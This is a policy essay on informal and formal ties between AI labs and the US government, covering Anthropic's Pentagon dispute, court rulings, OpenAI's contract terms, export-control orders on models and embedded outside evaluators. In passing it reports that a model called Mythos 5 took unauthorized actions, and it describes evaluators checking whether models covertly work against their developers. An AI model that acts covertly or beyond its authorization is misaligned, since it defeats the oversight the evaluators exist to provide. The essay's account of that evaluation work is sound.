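Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, roughly meaning weapons that kill without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, because it couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon granted the facility clearance while both limits were in force,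 so it evidently didn't regard them as a security risk then.

### Three months of talks

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its whole workforce. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

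From early December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also thought AI allowed new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

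Anthropic had access. Its chief executive was in direct contact with the responsible official for three months, and a former CIA deputy director on its advisory council could hardly have arranged anything better. Council members may have tried to help in private, but if they did, it wasn't enough.

Michael also had little room to compromise. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so a concession to Anthropic would have meant an exception to Hegseth's policy. Meanwhile, Amodei made his case in public, publishing a long essay in January that called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and discussing the subject with The New York Times in February.

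Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

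These threats are hard to reconcile, since a supply-chain designation implies that a company endangers national security, while using the Defense Production Act implies that it is essential. Both were credible enough to worry any company. Amodei still refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The company had said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". In terms of the earlier calculation, complying would have harmed Anthropic more than the loss of goodwill and a very likely penalty combined.

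### The penalties

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and NASA began to drop Claude.

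Hegseth didn't carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, the only one of his options that might have given the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. The penalties he chose instead could hurt Anthropic badly. The company told the courts that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but the penalties didn't make it change its terms.

The two sides also kept talking. On March 2 Michael signed a memo describing Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat", and on March 4 he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract, writing "I think we are very close here." In April Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before making it available outside the company. Anthropic described Amodei's subsequent talks with senior White House officials as productive, and according to news reports, the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy the model.

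A defender of informal ties could point out that personal contact survived a public break, and it probably did help officials and the company cooperate on Mythos so soon afterward. But the officials had a more obvious motive to cooperate, because Mythos could find software flaws that other models missed. They might have been less forgiving of a lab with the same personal ties and a weaker model.

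### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic went to two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws.

On August 27 the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company's speech, and the Fifth by punishing it without giving it a chance to respond. It also found that Hegseth had misused a law Congress passed to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. In it he warned that Anthropic might use back doors to disable Claude during a battle. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

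The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, because the company had criticized the Pentagon's views and become increasingly hostile in the press. This is a problem for the theory of informal ties, which relies on trust to spare the state from using its legal powers. Officials cited the loss of trust as their reason for using those powers. They lost that trust less than eight months after awarding the $200 million agreement, and the company's facility clearance, which had taken 18 months to obtain, did not protect it.

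The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit considered a designation under a different law, a 2018 statute on security in federal purchasing. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. At a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify excluding the company.

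The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the supply chain risk designation. Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

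The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the best argument for the Pentagon, which is that a supplier able to withhold, change or attach conditions to critical technology creates an operational risk whatever its intentions. This is a sensible worry for a military planner, but it applies to every lab that sells models to the Pentagon, and less to Anthropic than to some others, since Anthropic couldn't reach its models after delivery.

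The two rulings are compatible. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, and even the California judge agreed that it could do so by choosing another supplier. The judge rejected the wider punishment, including Hegseth's order that military contractors boycott the company. The courts therefore left the government considerable power as a customer but limited its power to punish a company for disagreeing.

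On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the petition warns that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The petition was still undecided on November 20. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor.

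Many former officials publicly sided with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting the company from former heads of the armed services, former senior national-security officials, and Leon Panetta, who once ran both the CIA and the Pentagon. The only brief it lists for the government came from a fellow of the America First Policy Institute. Anthropic's supporters had as much experience and standing as anyone a lab could recruit, but the Pentagon didn't change its position. Former officials evidently have little influence once the current secretary has made up his mind.

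### OpenAI's February agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused.

OpenAI says it nevertheless kept three "red lines", which bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scores. Two of these match Anthropic's, but OpenAI's contract words them differently. Anthropic's limits applied even to uses the law allowed. OpenAI's published clause stops the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

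OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by changing its own rules. The published text supports this better for weapons than for surveillance. It cites the January 25, 2023 version of the Pentagon's autonomous-weapons directive, but lists several surveillance laws without excluding later amendments. This may soon matter, because in June the White House told the Pentagon to update the weapons directive within 90 days.

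OpenAI also relies on practical barriers. It runs the models in the cloud behind its own filters, doesn't install them on devices such as drones, and has the cleared staff described earlier.

On March 2 OpenAI announced a revision to its agreement with the Pentagon. It prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them through personal data that the government has bought. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, wouldn't use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The prohibition doesn't cover surveillance that the user didn't intend, which Amodei had worried about. But three days after accepting "all lawful purposes", OpenAI had a limit fairly close to one that the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for insisting on.

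A lab may find it easier to bargain with officials after agreeing with them in principle. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and his statements suggest that he cared more about keeping a company from deciding what the military could do than about watching Americans. If that was his real concern, a lab that accepted the military's authority to decide could still get many of the limits it wanted.

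OpenAI had less success on Anthropic's behalf, even though it had a former NSA director on its board and a new classified contract. It asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to try to resolve the dispute, and it told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be labeled a supply-chain risk. Hegseth still signed the formal designation on March 3.

### Eight suppliers in May

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the AI start-up Reflection. All eight agreed to make their technology available on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Google reportedly accepted that it would have no veto over lawful military decisions, eight years after its employees pressured it into leaving Project Maven.

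Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that one partner hadn't wanted to work with the Pentagon the way the department wanted. DefenseScoop noted that it was unclear whether all eight were already authorized to operate on the classified networks. Even so, the Pentagon had dealt with Anthropic's refusal much as it dealt with Google's in 2018, by buying from other companies. If Anthropic had been the only company able to do the work, the Pentagon would have had to accept the two limits, go without, or try something like the Defense Production Act.

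### Contract rules after the dispute

The White House turned this experience into general policy on June 5 with NSPM-11. The memorandum bars companies from having the power to disable or alter military AI systems. It also requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. This requirement extends to subcontractors, so a lab can't avoid it by selling through a company like Palantir.

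An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year if national security requires it, for example to share intelligence about threats or to test a model. The agency head must report each waiver in writing to the president's science and national-security advisers within 30 days.

NSPM-11 could be more of a problem for OpenAI than for Anthropic if officials judged companies by their technical ability to block a military use. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud and can update the filters around them, whereas Anthropic delivers a finished model that it can't reach afterward. If officials judged companies by past conduct instead, Anthropic would have the bigger problem.

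Informal ties could matter here because "pattern of conduct" is a vague standard and granting a waiver is a matter of judgment. A lab whose managers know the officials involved may well get the benefit of the doubt. But the contract and the power to end it would still belong to the government.

### The June decisions on new models

The administration also asked for a say over the release of new models. Under the voluntary framework in the June 2 executive order, labs can let the government review a new model for up to 30 days before release, focusing on advanced cyber capabilities and other security risks. The order expressly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the same part of the order provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model has become dangerous, which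 a mandatory system would also need.

Ten days later the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a model without a licensing law. In a letter described in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of all its users, so it withdrew the models from everyone, as Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains. Lutnick lifted the order on June 30.

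This was a full veto, because Anthropic wanted to sell the models and one letter stopped sales worldwide. In February, the government had wanted Anthropic to act but could only punish it for refusing. The formal powers that officials used in 2026 were therefore good for stopping a lab but poor for making it act.

It is less clear that they used this veto well. Lawfare reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as further proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the decision rested on no formal test or agreed threshold, which made it hard to tell concern about safety from dislike of the company. The Harvard Law Review called export-control law "a strained fit". Just Security's *The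 Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* noted the irony that the government made Anthropic cut American allies off from a vital model a week after NSPM-11 declared that no supplier should be able to do that to the United States.

On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but instead began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was trying to reach a general release as fast as it could. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

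#### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. He concedes that no single step creates a license, but argues that together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the company may release it. Conner thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He objects mainly to the secrecy. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it.

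Conner (2026) returned to the subject in October with *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare. The framework was still secret, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it prevented labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner's description fits what happened in June, when the government blocked two models and delayed a third. But two interventions in two weeks are weak evidence of a lasting system. Under a normal licensing law, the government would also publish its criteria and let companies appeal, so the labs may face something less predictable than a license. Informal ties then become more valuable to a company, because officials can stop its launch and someone who knows them may be able to find out what they want.

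### Ties, pressure and outcomes compared

The public record allows a rough comparison of four labs:

| Company | Notable informal ties | Formal pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Advisory council of former officials; a defense-policy expert among its trustees | Threat to use the Defense Production Act; federal ban; supply-chain designation; export-control order | Kept its two limits and lost its Pentagon work; withdrew two models until the order ended |
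| OpenAI | Nakasone on its board; an executive commissioned in 2025 | None known against OpenAI itself | Accepted "all lawful purposes" with stated limits; restricted GPT-5.6 for about two weeks |
| Google | No member of Detachment 201 | None known in these disputes | Joined the May agreements; reportedly accepted that it had no veto |
| Meta | Its chief technology officer in Detachment 201 | None known in these disputes | Not among the eight companies in May |

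The number of ties doesn't predict the outcome. Anthropic had the largest group of former officials and by far the worst break with the government. Google had nobody in Detachment 201 and signed an agreement, while Meta had an officer in the unit but wasn't on the list of signatories, perhaps because it hadn't sought an agreement.

The events contradict the strong claim that informal ties keep working when a lab and the state disagree about something important. Those ties didn't prevent the break with Anthropic, and officials then used contracts, a supply-chain designation and export controls. The government didn't take ownership of Anthropic or any other frontier lab, which fits the weaker claim that a government can manage without nationalization if it has enough other formal powers. The events don't prove the weaker claim, because the government never got Claude on the terms it wanted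 and was able to do without them.

The comparison can't establish why the companies fared so differently, because there are only four of them and they differ in much more than their national-security ties. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" company, and in a leaked memo to staff Amodei blamed the Pentagon's hostility partly on Anthropic's failure to support Trump and its support for AI regulation. Political dislike could have turned an ordinary contract dispute into a government-wide ban no matter who sat on Anthropic's council. Anthropic was also the first of these labs to do classified work, so it was always likely to be the first to face a dispute over limits.

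The most important conversations may be private, too. Perhaps a former official persuaded Hegseth not to use the Defense Production Act, or helped arrange the April talks about Mythos. If so, informal ties prevented something worse, and the public record would look the same as it does now.

### Why OpenAI complied

OpenAI is a better example for defenders of informal ties, who would expect officials to influence a lab without formal control. The company, which has a retired general on its board, gave up its planned open launch of GPT-5.6 after officials asked it to restrict the model. No law required the restriction, and no agency is known to have ordered it. OpenAI had also reached terms with the Pentagon, which Anthropic had been unable to do.

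The rival explanation is that both times, OpenAI had just seen the government punish Anthropic. It announced its Pentagon agreement within hours of Trump's ban, and it restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks after the export-control letter. The Center for American Progress considers it certain that OpenAI took note. Outsiders cannot be certain of the company's motives, but the timing favors this explanation for GPT-5.6, because by late June every lab knew that a refusal might bring a letter from the Commerce Department.

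OpenAI may also have had weaker objections. It said it believed the military needed strong AI models and that it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the labs. A company with those views gives up less by agreeing to "all lawful purposes" than one that considers the phrase a betrayal of its founding purpose. Warm relations, fear of punishment and weak objections would all have led OpenAI to say yes, so it's impossible to tell from its answer alone which of them explains it.

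The May agreements are weak evidence that a lab didn't need someone like Nakasone to agree, since companies as different as Oracle, Nvidia and Reflection accepted similar wording. But they had all seen what happened to Anthropic, so they may have agreed out of fear. OpenAI's internal records might be more useful. If they show that the company decided on a limited release before June 12, the letter to Anthropic can't have been the reason.

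## Whether the ties erode independence

A lab that agrees to a government request is still independent if it could have refused. OpenAI may have restricted GPT-5.6 because it thought officials had a good point, so the restriction alone doesn't show that it lost its independence.

A company is independent of the government if it can turn down lawful requests and protect its users from demands that have no legal basis. The government is independent of a company if it can regulate, buy from and punish that company impartially. A tie can damage one side's independence and leave the other's intact. Patent examiners who go easy on a future employer make the government less impartial, but the employer is still as free to refuse the government. In the SHAMROCK program, both sides gave up some independence, since the telegraph companies handed over their customers' messages and officials promised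 not to prosecute them.

Hostility between the government and a lab can do as much damage as close ties. Anthropic kept its independence by refusing the Pentagon, but the California court found that the government then treated the company unfairly. Fewer informal ties wouldn't have prevented that.

One way to look for lost independence is to ask whether a lab would give the same answer if the request came from an official nobody there knew. The same test applies to an official with ties to the lab, who might treat a dangerous model differently if another lab had built it.

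### User data and the former NSA director

Edward Snowden made the best-known objection to these ties the day after OpenAI announced Paul Nakasone's appointment. He told people never to trust OpenAI or its products, according to *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision to put a former NSA director* (Roytburg, 2024). He said there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board, presumably meaning surveillance, and called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". He had already criticized OpenAI in 2023 for refusing to publish its training data, models and weights.

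OpenAI gave almost the opposite reason, saying it wanted Nakasone's help protecting customer data, among other things. The appointment alone isn't enough to tell who is right, because people who know how to protect data from spies usually also know how spies get it.

A single director has little direct power over user data. Nakasone can ask managers how they store conversations with ChatGPT, and he can vote on how long the company should keep them. He can't order an engineer to copy them for the NSA, and he can't properly pass them on himself. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that hold the public's messages from voluntarily giving their contents to the government. It has exceptions, such as when someone's life is in danger, and courts haven't fully settled how it applies to chatbots.

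The NSA also has legal ways to demand data from a company that don't depend on who sits on the board. The more realistic worry is about decisions the law leaves to OpenAI, such as how hard to fight a doubtful demand. A director who spent a career making such demands may find most of them reasonable, and the other directors may defer to that experience. Users would then have less protection, even though nobody had broken the law.

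The best evidence would be a record of how often OpenAI contested or narrowed government demands before and after June 2024. OpenAI publishes counts of government requests for user data, but the law lets companies report national-security demands only in broad ranges. No public evidence shows that Nakasone has weakened the protection of anyone's data. Snowden's accusation therefore goes well beyond the known facts, but OpenAI can't easily disprove it.

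### Staff who object to military work

Employees can help a company stay independent. If a chief executive tells the Pentagon that valuable engineers will resign over a contract, officials can't easily dismiss that reason for refusing it.

In late February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their companies to refuse the permissions the Pentagon was demanding from Anthropic, and warned that officials wanted each company to fear that the others would give in. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March, saying that surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomy deserved more deliberation. Google joined the Pentagon's group of suppliers in May.

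The staff protests didn't keep either company out of classified work, though they may have encouraged OpenAI to add its ban on domestic surveillance in early March. They had less effect than the protests of 2018, when Google dropped Project Maven.

Informal ties could weaken this protection further. Directors and executives with military contacts may hear the Pentagon's reasons at length and in confidence, while engineers learn about a contract after managers have signed it. If the reasons are classified, managers can't share them with most staff, who then can't question them. It would be a sign of a problem if managers stopped consulting staff about defense work, or if objectors were denied promotions. But a company that listens to its staff and then overrules them may still be independent, since it may want military contracts for its own reasons.

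### Officials, advisers and testers

The most familiar danger on the government's side is that an official who tests a lab's model hopes for a job there and so understates a worrying result, perhaps without noticing. A second team could check for this by regrading a sample of the results without knowing which lab built the model.

Executives who advise the military in their own field can influence a purchase even if they have no say over vendors, because they can help define what the Army needs before it seeks bids. If a requirement calls for a feature that only one company offers, other companies can't win the contract. The best evidence of this influence would be early drafts of the requirement, with a record of who commented on them. A rise in contracts with only one bidder would be a useful warning.

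Government testers may also hold back criticism because they need the labs' permission to test the next model. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested several of Anthropic's models and helped improve their safeguards. But it didn't get to test Claude Fable 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Some weeks before, the institute had flagged unauthorized actions by an earlier model, Mythos 5. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was punishing the institute, but a tester in that position has reason to wonder. The evidence would be much stronger if critical testers repeatedly lost access while friendly ones kept it.

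The American arrangement is voluntary too, and officials have been reluctant to publicize it. The Cairo Review notes that the Commerce Department published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary testing, and soon took it down.

### Applying the Huawei standard to American labs

The United States has its own standard for judging companies with links to a foreign state. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee investigated Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone-network equipment. The committee complained that Huawei wouldn't properly explain its relationship with the Chinese government, the role of the Communist Party committee inside the company, or the military background of its founder, Ren Zhengfei. The House committee's public report offered no proof that Huawei had used its equipment to spy, but the committee still recommended keeping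 Huawei out of government systems and advised private companies to buy elsewhere.

In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's equipment, and in 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to the company. They reasoned that a company with close links to a rival state might be unable to refuse that state's orders, and that nobody should wait for proof before protecting a sensitive network.

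A German ministry that applied the same standard to OpenAI would find a former NSA director on the board, a contract for classified military work, and a former executive who was commissioned as an Army officer while at the company. It would also find that the US government could cut foreigners off from a lab's models with a single letter. If reported links and the possibility of pressure are enough to exclude a supplier, the ministry should keep OpenAI out of its most sensitive systems as well.

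The most important difference between American and Chinese companies is their ability to refuse the government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work. Chinese companies can sue government agencies over some decisions, but not over acts of state in defense or foreign affairs. In the United States, Apple publicly refused in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two courts and won much of what it wanted in one of them.

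American courts are a less reliable protection in secret cases. In 2007 Yahoo refused to give the government some users' communications without individual warrants. It lost before two secret courts, and the government threatened a fine of $250,000 a day. The public didn't learn these details until 2014.

These protections also do much less for foreigners. The Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, generally doesn't cover a German citizen in Germany. The limits that Anthropic defended and OpenAI later negotiated concern surveillance of Americans. A German ministry can reasonably think that OpenAI is more independent of the US government than Huawei is of China's, and still decline to rely on that independence.

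The right answer probably depends on the use. A foreign defense ministry has good reason to avoid both companies for secret work, but a school that wants help with lesson plans has little to fear from Nakasone. A buyer that worries mainly about losing access could also download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. The model would keep working if relations with the supplier's government broke down, though it could still have hidden flaws.

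### How Beijing and European buyers see the ties

Anthropic's refusal hasn't persuaded Chinese analysts that American labs are independent. According to The Cairo Review, they see the clash with the Pentagon, and the placement of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington won't let a company's values override national security. This is a fair reading of what the government wanted, but it gives too little weight to the fact that Anthropic refused and stayed in business.

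American analysts often make a similar mistake about China, treating private Chinese labs as effectively nationalized. Each government then has a reason to tighten its ties to its own labs, which gives the other more evidence for its suspicions. As a remedy, the essay suggests an international forum on AI safety that includes China, an idea Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has also raised. Such a forum would give Beijing some information about American labs beyond what it can guess from board appointments.

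European buyers seem more concerned about American law than about individual former officials. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without France's consent, although he said this had never happened. Later that year the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative, after the Trump administration had sanctioned some of the court's officials. In January 2026 the French government announced that its departments would replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French tool by 2027.

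These decisions concern ordinary software, but a European company choosing an AI model faces the same risk. The June export-control order cut off Anthropic's customers in allied countries too. According to eWeek, only selected American organizations could use a later model, Mythos 5.1, when it was released, though Anthropic was working to expand access. The Cairo Review predicts that such episodes will make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad, because Washington can't withdraw them. This is only a forecast, but it suggests that a visible use of formal power reduces foreign trust in American labs more than having a general on the board does.

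### Why close contact may be worth the risk

A defender of informal ties can argue that labs need them to protect against espionage. Constantin's list of recent cases includes a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking Palantir employees. The head of Strider, a company that tracks state-backed spying, said foreign governments now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. A software company can't be expected to defeat a foreign intelligence service by itself, and nearly all the people with the most experience of doing so have worked for a government. A lab that refused to hire them in order to prove its independence could lose its model weights to a foreign state, which would be a far worse loss of control.

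The government also needs the labs' knowledge, and contact with them can prevent a cruder intervention. For example, officials dropped the idea of barring foreign staff from frontier models after companies objected. If Commerce officials didn't know in June that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, one frank conversation with an engineer there might have led to a narrower export-control order.

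These are strong reasons for officials and labs to talk, and complete separation would probably make both worse at their jobs. But they do less to justify tolerating conflicts of interest. The engineer in this example doesn't need to be an officer or a former official, and the Commerce Department could keep a record of the call. Espionage is a harder case because a useful warning may have to stay secret, but the government can still warn a lab about a spy without any of its officials expecting a job there later.

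### Cooling-off periods, recusal and public registers

Federal cooling-off rules do little about an official who was lenient while hoping for a job offer. A one-year ban on taking the job at all would address this more directly, and federal procurement law already imposes a similar ban. Officials who held certain key roles in awarding a contract worth more than $10 million can't accept pay from the winning contractor for a year, with some exceptions for unrelated parts of the company.

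Congress could extend that rule to officials who test frontier models or recommend restrictions on them. Fewer people would apply, because many AI researchers would hesitate to take a government job that kept them out of the leading labs for a year afterward. Paying them during that year would help, and the expense would be small compared with the harm a biased decision about a dangerous model could do.

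Recusal works best when the conflict is narrow. An official who owns shares in one lab can leave that lab's case to a colleague. But frontier AI is a small field, and if many experts had to withdraw as broadly as Paul Christiano did, too few knowledgeable people might be left to make a decision. Recusal also depends on someone noticing the conflict.

A public register would make conflicts easier to notice. Outsiders now have to piece the ties together from press releases, company filings and news reports. A register could list the former officials who work for each lab, the executives who hold commissions and the projects they advise on, and meetings between senior officials and lab managers. The European Commission and the British government already publish some of their meetings with outside interests. The register should give only the number of cleared employees at each lab, because a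 list of names would help foreign spies choose targets.

A register would mainly help journalists and congressional staff compare contacts with later decisions, as researchers have done with politically connected boards. It would show that two people met but not what one of them agreed to do, and it would miss a phone call between old friends.

### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators who can see inside a lab and publish what they find could make the government less dependent on the labs for information.

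In October 2026 Anthropic gave such access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in predefined categories, and that Anthropic decides what falls into them. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the categories include customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

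Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". The program OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is considerably narrower. The four organizations taking part, with METR's arrangement at Anthropic for comparison, have these terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Its own assessments, with redactions in set categories |
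| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model through rewards | Versions of the model and records from that run | Its findings, with redactions of confidential information |
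| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | A report on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Its researchers work with OpenAI's | Some findings, though it mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce isn't taking payment for the work, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

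Evaluators have particular difficulty talking with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees who know something embarrassing would therefore have good reason not to tell Apollo.

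OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the program, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. That seems right. The terms do let evaluators tell the public about many of the limits on their work, so readers can judge how much weight a report deserves. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this permission as essential.

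Evaluators who disagree with OpenAI about access or redactions can appeal to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on that committee, so he may help decide how much the public learns about OpenAI's models.

#### The evaluators' own independence

Evaluators have ties to the labs as well. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from personal donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from personal donations by OpenAI employees. The donations were unrestricted, and Transluce recuses anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. But an organization that gets a third of its revenue from one lab's employees would find it hard to antagonize people at that lab.

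Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges also argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but the comparison is weak because a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

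METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) is a useful test. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers more than the categories it had described three weeks earlier. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR told readers this and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

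METR also judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI's contribution to the research explained most of the speedup, though with substantial uncertainty. Many people found this conclusion alarming, and social ties evidently didn't stop METR from publishing it. A British House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing material because it could help other developers, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

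A government could strengthen the evaluators by paying them, guaranteeing their access by law, and letting a small number of officials see the full evidence. Anthropic has set a December 15 target for a proposal on government support, including funding, access and independence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that an evaluator can stop a release.

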